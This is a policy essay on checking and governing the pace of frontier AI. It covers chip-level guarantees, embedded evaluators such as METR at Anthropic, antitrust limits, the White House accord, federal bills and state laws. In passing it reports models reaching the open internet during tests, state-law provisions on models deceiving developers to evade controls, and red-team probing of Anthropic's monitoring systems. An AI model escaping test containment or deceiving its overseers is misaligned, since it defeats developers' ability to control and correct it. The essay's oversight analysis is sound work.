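Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could confirm what the chip had done, or block work that broke an agreed rule. Engineers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In principle, it could detect many violations while revealing very little, by comparing the chip's memory with the declared job and reporting only the result.

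Rivals would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that countries could design it together and make each other justify every choice, so that nobody could easily slip in a hidden weakness. Countries that couldn't work together might use two processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differed. Doubling the parts would raise the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think a rise in overhead from 5% to 10%, for example, would be bearable.

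An international body would then watch production and test a random sample of the finished devices in detail. If it tests one device in 1,000, its chance of finding at least one of *n* altered devices is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63% for 1,000 altered devices and 95% for 3,000. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale tampering, which a big forbidden training run would need. It cannot detect chips that never had the device, so countries would have to register and monitor their existing chip stocks.

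In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a hardware-based check in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They expected that a determined state could get around most hardware-based checks until researchers made substantial progress, and they noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against attack.

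A processor that can block work also gives power to whoever writes its rules. A government that feared losing the use of its chips in a crisis might accept hardware that reports violations but refuse hardware that prevents them. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement. This would protect each country from the others, but it would also let one of them block action against a violation.

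### Inspectors, witnesses and spies

Until the hardware is ready, Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors more access instead. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, read its records and watch the equipment can rely less on the chips themselves. This is the quickest route to an agreement, but it also exposes the most, so it faces the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors would still see only the sites they knew about, though they could learn something from a refusal. In nuclear inspections, a country that won't cooperate invites the presumption that it is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself.

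Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little or no new technology. They could also catch things that equipment would miss, such as a team secretly using permitted chips for forbidden research. A whistleblower programme reveals few trade secrets if staff may report only violations, and only privately to a designated body. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's consent, but outsiders have trouble checking the agencies' claims.

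How well these methods would work is unclear. Baker and colleagues think it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Automation makes this worse because it reduces the number of possible witnesses. A forbidden training project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need far fewer if AI agents did most of the work. Scher and Thiergart considered making AI systems refuse to take part in violations. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

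Better checks might also ease the dispute over chip exports. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could confirm how a buyer used its chips, it could ban particular uses instead of refusing to sell to whole countries. China would then get something in return for accepting inspection, although inspection can't make up for a badly chosen limit.

### The terms companies give evaluators

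Companies can let outsiders check their work without waiting for new hardware or a treaty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore shows the information to outsiders, who report their conclusions.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture to prevent leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says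 it generally tries to share such details when a risk assessment needs them, after an internal review. The six work apart from METR's other researchers, who can't see their work.

In November, OpenAI announced its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
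| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second level | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Close to an employee's | As at the second level |
| OpenAI (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) | An agreed scope for each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

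At Anthropic's second and third levels, the company can't veto findings and can redact only narrow categories of information. Evaluators can publicly object to redactions as long as they don't reveal what the company removed. Both companies had wanted more control. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that they had sought a significant say over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. On October 14, METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose the limits on their access.

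Delays in publication harm an agreement between rivals more than they harm ordinary safety research. In the repeated game, restraint survives only if the parties detect cheating soon enough, and every week between an evaluator's discovery and its publication delays detection further. An agreement could avoid this by letting evaluators tell the other parties immediately that a company had broken a limit, and publish the details later.

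### METR's review at Anthropic

METR did its most revealing work at Anthropic under different terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a METR review that ran from August 12 to October 29, for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from that of the embedded evaluators, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review's heavy redactions therefore don't show how the newer terms will work.

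METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to review how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the reviewers test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and the efficiency of its methods, staff surveys, and records of its spending on running AI agents. The reviewers also interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive, and that the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics.

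Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

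That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look steeper. METR also considered whether Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

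METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting staff rather than working alone, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

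Readers can't examine much of the reasoning behind METR's findings. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but thought publication could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

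METR learned a great deal, much more than everyone else did. Having a trusted intermediary inspect a company doesn't remove Coe and Vaynman's problem, because rivals still have to take the intermediary's word. The problem might affect an agreement less than it affected this review. METR was trying to explain why research had sped up, which is what a competitor would like to know. Whether a company had used a new model for research before its waiting period ended is a yes-or-no question, and the answer would reveal very little.

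METR's access did allow it to correct a public claim by Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speed had less than doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2. According to the same article, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

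METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report could not have compared it with the private version. Anthropic itself gave METR the private version, so the episode doesn't show that METR would find something the company was trying to hide.

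The review was also slow. METR published its findings on November 5, 85 days after the review started, while Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days before using a new model for capability research. With continuous access, the embedded team should notice a breach much sooner, especially if it can see which models the researchers are running.

### How independent the evaluators are

Shortly after Amodei promised to admit evaluators, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't do the job because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The records of METR's money, contracts and work support some of these objections better than others.

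METR does not appear to depend on Anthropic financially. Donors pay for its work, and it takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. This is a benefit, but METR could do without it. However, donors can also have ties to a developer, so an evaluator's refusal of the developer's fees is not enough to establish its independence.

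METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would disqualify some METR staff from work on Anthropic. Financial records can't resolve this objection. Stricter rules on who may work on which company could, but few people have the skills for this work and many of them know one another.

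The contracts mostly support Gyges on authority. When Anthropic asked METR to investigate several incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, it agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees disclose confidential information. But the agreement ran for eight weeks, and extending it would require both sides' consent. Developers also choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, a comparison it admits is imperfect, but banks can't choose or dismiss their supervisors.

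Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warns that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The autumn review took about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company.

Small teams can still find serious problems. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood Research reported a similar test at OpenAI, which took two people three weeks. But confirming that a company has kept a promise is like showing that no weaknesses remain, which takes far more work than finding a few.

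METR's willingness to criticise is the best evidence in its favour. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's November criticism appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a bad review might have been costly. Investors may not have seen it as bad, though, since they also learned from it that Anthropic's models were improving faster. Outsiders can't tell whether METR has ever softened a finding to keep its access.

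An evaluator with wide access also becomes a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. It believed they had reached no sensitive information. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a theft from it could expose two rivals. Working with both companies could also make METR useful if they agreed to shared restraint, because each could learn from an evaluator it already knows whether the other was keeping its promise.

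That would work only if neither company could end METR's access when the findings became inconvenient. Amodei's outline for a law would remove that option by making embedded evaluators compulsory. But the law would do less to make evaluators independent if developers could still choose which ones to admit.

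## What changes when companies negotiate privately, at the White House or through Congress

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talked to one another about safety, signed an accord at the White House and pushed for new federal laws. Their stated goals changed little across these settings, so comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much the forum matters.

### The private talks

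Outsiders know least about the talks among the companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, spoke about them in mid-September, according to Business Today. The news site The Information had already reported that the companies were in talks and working on an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

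Nobody in such talks can force another company to accept a term. On November 30, Altman and Brockman were still proposing that developers agree on a joint limit, and by early December the companies had not announced one.

A company that broke a private promise would mainly have to fear that its rivals would start racing again. Companies can usually strengthen a promise by putting it in a contract, so that they can sue whoever breaks it. But an agreement among developers to slow down together might violate competition law, in which case American courts wouldn't enforce it.

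### Why a joint slowdown may be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

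A joint slowdown could count as a restriction of output, because output can include a product's quality and how fast it improves. If three developers promised not to train anything stronger than their current models until next summer, customers would have to wait for better models, and no developer would have to worry about the other two winning those customers first. A cartel that held back production would have much the same effects. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument would be unlikely to save the agreement if a court decided that its only purpose was to restrict output.

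The rule of reason might not protect a pacing agreement either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, decided in 1978, a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants in a Sherman Act case cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Supporters of pacing make a similar argument when they say that competition makes developers rush their safety work. Developers would need a different defense, perhaps that customers will buy more AI once they can trust it.

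Much of what the companies want to do avoids this problem. Section 1 applies to agreements, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's 11-day pause or Anthropic's six-week delay as long as each company decided alone. Companies can also host embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors. Holland & Knight expects a court to distinguish sharply between companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables and companies that promise to slow down together.

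The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, gives partial antitrust protection. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If members notify the government of their venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount.

This suits joint research on alignment but not a slowdown. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a pacing agreement would. The Act also protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a body must have open procedures and balance the interests of those it affects, and a group of three leading developers might struggle to show that it does both.

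### Why Anthropic wanted a waiver and OpenAI didn't

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and in a footnote he suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Miller (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lehane said that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, but that the three companies didn't need one to work together on safety.

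Both could be right, because they seem to have meant different activities. Companies can probably share test methods and fund research together under existing law. But Amodei's plan also included limits on training computation and on the use of AI to improve AI, which are legally much riskier. If OpenAI expected the talks to cover only what was already legal, it didn't expect them to produce a shared limit.

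A waiver would also give the companies only partial protection. The Justice Department can tell them it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers, competitors and state attorneys general could still sue. Only Congress could remove that risk, by changing the law. The companies would also need goodwill from the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair had already said he was suspicious of the request.

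Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the proposed exemption "a ruse". Lehane's remark gives critics some support. If the companies can already cooperate on safety, they need an exemption mainly for agreements that restrain competition, which are the ones a cartel would want. But a sincere attempt at pacing needs the same agreements, so the request alone isn't enough to show a company's motive. The exemption's terms would be better evidence, because a cartel would have little use for one that covered only published limits, expired after a year or two and required officials to attend every meeting.

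The companies could avoid the problem by persuading lawmakers to impose a limit. Competitors may lawfully lobby together for a law that restrains them all, and a company that obeys such a law hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

### The text of the White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 17 days after Amodei's essay. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, among those who attended but didn't sign.

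Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of control for each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
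4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The language about hacking followed incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. Amodei had asked for much more that month, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had backed him, at least in general terms.

| What Amodei asked for in September | What the accord contains |
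|---|---|
| Evaluators with continuing, employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no specified level of access |
| Common safety standards | A promise to meet regularly and develop them |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They therefore made six parallel promises, none of which depends on what the other signatories do. This avoids most of the antitrust problem but gives up the main advantage of a shared limit, which is that it delays rivals by the same amount of time.

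Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord gives no company the right to inspect another. Each auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board, and nobody has to publish the findings or send them to the government. The accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

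The text sets no deadline or penalty, and says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. As a response to calls for a slower pace, it looks like a face-saving agreement that relieves pressure but is too weak to achieve its purpose. The four layers could still make individual companies safer, especially any that had no outside auditor before.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

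The White House had relied on voluntary promises before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

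Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only 52%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

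A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It could guard its weights well and, for good security reasons, say nothing about it. But rivals deciding whether to hold back need evidence, and an undisclosed safeguard reassures them little more than a missing one. The gap between OpenAI's score and the average also suggests that a voluntary promise lets each company decide how much to do.

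The 2026 accord would be even harder to score from public information. An outsider could find out whether a company had hired an auditor, but not what the auditor had found unless the company chose to publish it.

### Signs of compliance since September

There is little evidence yet that the accord has changed anyone's conduct. Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's agreements with four assessors appear to satisfy the third layer, but both companies had already promised to admit evaluators when they signed the accord.

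In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials from several agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Members of the group met representatives of the six signatories on December 3 and set the first dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

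- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These dates at least let outsiders see whether a company is late, though the White House announced no penalty for missing one. They also suggest that some signatories still had no auditor nine weeks after signing, which casts doubt on AI Central's claim that the frontier developers among them already had the necessary arrangements.

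### When the White House did compel companies

The administration had been much firmer a few months earlier. That summer, officials made Anthropic suspend two models and OpenAI delay a third. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks. But the scheme Trump ordered officials to design in June was voluntary. Developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days.

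The White House compelled companies when it saw a threat to national security, but settled for voluntary promises when companies warned of a danger that Trump called a hoax. Even its compulsory measures did not restrict internal use.

Presidents can also quickly undo their predecessors' work. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

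### Three bills in Congress

Congress can pass laws that bind companies whether or not they agree, and a president can't repeal those laws alone. But Congress works slowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June and then divided it into separate bills. None of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

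By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Frontier developers, with continuing assessment of those that spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
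| Who tests the models | Licensed independent assessors | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Internal use | Assessors can examine internal models | The required approval applies to releases | Evaluators test models before internal use |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Department | The new regulator, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |

Trahan and Obernolte's original FRONTIER Act would have applied directly to internal use. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on fresh findings. Ignoring an order could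 cost $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over the full 90 days. A penalty of this size would lower T, the payoff from cheating in the repeated game.

The July bill had a serious gap because it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. The new regulator could have raised the threshold but not lowered it, so the gap would probably have grown as training became more efficient.

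Trahan published a revised outline of the bill on November 19. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that on-site assessors would have access to internal models and staff. Developers would choose their own assessors at first, but the Commerce Department would assign them once it had licensed enough. Having the department assign assessors would answer one of the main objections to METR's position at Anthropic, that the company being assessed chooses its assessor. If a company didn't fix a persistent problem, the department could, after a hearing, order it to act. The bill would still set no binding federal safety standards.

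Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the administration's restrictions, a rule about releases would not have covered the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

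Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if it became law in January 2027, the limits on growth would probably not start until July 2028, four months after the date by which Altman and Pachocki thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.

The bills also differ on whether the government should do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers. But CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Otherwise, a mandatory test would either delay every model or become a formality.

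Some narrower bills don't cover internal use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only systems offered to other people, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Either limit would have excluded the prototype's part in the attack.

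Another bill would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their research is done by AI without human review. An agreement on internal use would need this information, but developers could decline to take part, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

### What the companies asked Congress for

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. According to commentary quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and developers would have to take part, but CAISI's role would be to recommend changes and "not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI also wanted federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The capability limits OpenAI proposed in November would go much further than this blueprint.

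Anthropic supported stronger regulation in public than in the draft bill it privately gave to members of Congress. Axios reported in the summer that Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release from the start. Under the draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FAA can ground an aircraft without asking a judge. The bill also required that the model threaten harm soon, on about the scale set in the original FRONTIER Act, which was over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt.

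In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them since June. Setting a high bar for orders and requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary restrictions, a reasonable concern after the summer's improvised ones, but would also make it harder to stop a model in time. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the legislative principles Amodei published on November 30 would let states go further than federal law.

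### What state law already requires

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they make of their internal AI use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law as filling a gap left by Congress.

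New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

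These duties produce information that an agreement could use, but none of them makes a developer slow down. They may also miss some important incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, unless a model has deceived its developer to evade controls. A model's escape might therefore not count if it injured nobody.

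The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties in the same areas. Trahan's revision would allow stronger state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The White House had taken the opposite approach in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Forum or political will

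| | Private talks | White House | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The president and six companies | Elected members of both parties, with companies and critics lobbying them |
| What it can require | Only what each company accepts, and a joint limit on pace may be illegal | Voluntary promises, or restrictions on access under existing law | Limits on training, internal use and release |
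| Who enforces it | Nobody | Each company's own board, under the accord | Federal officials and courts |
| Result by December 4, 2026 | No announced joint limit | Four layers of control, with first dates but no penalties | Three serious proposals, none of them law |

Political will explains more of these differences than the forum does. The White House imposed restrictions in the summer and accepted voluntary promises in September, although its legal powers hadn't changed. The day after Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Less than three months later, under the same congressional rules, members of Congress were proposing direct limits on the growth of AI capabilities because the July hack and the midterm elections had changed what politicians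 wanted to do.

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

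The forum matters more in private talks, where competition law is an obstacle even for companies that sincerely want a joint limit. It also affects how long a promise lasts, since a company can drop a voluntary commitment and a president can revoke an order, but ending a law takes another vote in Congress. Competition law also makes it hard to judge whether the companies want a limit, because each can publicly support a shared slowdown without having to sign one. A narrow exemption from Congress would test them, because they could no longer blame the law if they still didn't agree on a limit.

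## What changes when states negotiate by consensus, in coalitions or in pairs

Governments can lawfully agree to shared restraint, which companies may be unable to do, but they first have to settle where to negotiate. Diplomats use the term *forum shopping* for a government's choice of the body most likely to give it the result it wants. President Trump prefers to deal with China one to one, where no majority of smaller countries can outvote him. Britain wants to use the G20, a group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. The chair helps set the agenda, which matters to a country that can't compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

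The choice of forum usually involves a trade-off between how many countries a rule binds and how strict it is. If all the main producers of a weapon take part and any of them can block a decision, they will adopt only a rule that they all accept. A coalition of willing countries can agree on a much stricter rule, but it binds only them. Suppose a weak treaty would cut the whole world's stocks of some weapon by 5%, while a coalition that owns 30% of the stocks would destroy everything it has. The coalition would remove six times as much, provided outsiders don't build replacements. If it owned only 2% of the stocks, the weak treaty would remove more. Companies in the United States and China train the leading AI models, so a coalition that included neither country would be closer to the 2% case.

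### How the great powers steered the 1980 weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), signed in 1980, restricts landmines, booby traps and incendiary weapons such as napalm, but it has no inspections or penalties. In *Deflective Cooperation*, Mantilla (2023) studied why governments spent more than a decade making such a weak treaty. He read thousands of documents in the archives of Britain, the United States, France, Mexico and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and interviewed diplomats including Hans Blix, who led the campaign for Sweden.

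The campaign began at the United Nations in 1968, while the United States was using napalm in Vietnam. Sweden, Mexico, Austria and Yugoslavia led a coalition, mostly of newly independent countries, that wanted to ban several weapons outright. Neither superpower wanted this, because both were already negotiating limits on nuclear arms and thought those limits made their conventional weapons more necessary.

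They took part anyway because refusing would have been embarrassing. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where a 1971 resolution drawing attention to these weapons passed by 88 votes to 1. The United States, Britain and France could only abstain, and Britain withdrew a rival text that left weapons out. British diplomats wrote privately that they couldn't afford to be isolated. The superpowers were also competing for the goodwill of newly independent countries, so neither wanted to be the one blocking a humanitarian cause.

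After joining, they worked to slow the talks down. In 1973 Sweden accepted an American proposal to have experts discuss weapons separately from the main conference on the laws of war. Mantilla considers this the coalition's critical mistake. The experts met in the small Swiss cities of Lucerne and Lugano, with about 45 delegations, compared with 125 at the main conference. The ICRC's records suggest that it first chose these cities to save money. A British document gives another reason, that Blix would find it harder to gather support there than in Geneva.

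At these meetings Western experts presented their own studies and argued that the evidence of unnecessary suffering was inconclusive. Few of the poorer countries had specialists who could reply. In late 1974 a Soviet delegate approached the Americans about coordinating tactics, and the two sides worked together from then on.

Western governments also realised that they would lose credibility if they only criticised, so they began to offer their own drafts, which restricted how armies could use mines and napalm without banning either. They eagerly backed a Swiss proposal for a complete ban on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, which reportedly no country possessed. David Hughes-Morgan, a negotiator for the British defence ministry, wrote in 1977 that the ideal was "to be thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while making sure the work achieved nothing.

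The coalition still came close to winning a vote that year on Mexico's proposal for a permanent commission to review weapons. The vote was 59 to 32, and two countries changing sides would have given the proposal the two-thirds majority it needed. For the final talks the sceptics therefore wanted every decision made by consensus, so that any country could block it. They failed to get this into the rules, but the coalition accepted an informal promise to make "every effort" to reach consensus, which in practice gave the military powers a veto.

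Mantilla calls the treaty face-saving because it relieved pressure on governments that didn't want real limits, but he doesn't think it was empty. In the last week of negotiations, the United States dropped its objection to a rule protecting civilians in thinly populated areas from incendiary weapons, and the Soviet Union felt obliged to follow. Mexico won a procedure for reviewing the treaty later, which kept the subject out of a smaller forum that the superpowers controlled. Diplomats used that procedure in November 2026 to argue about autonomous weapons.

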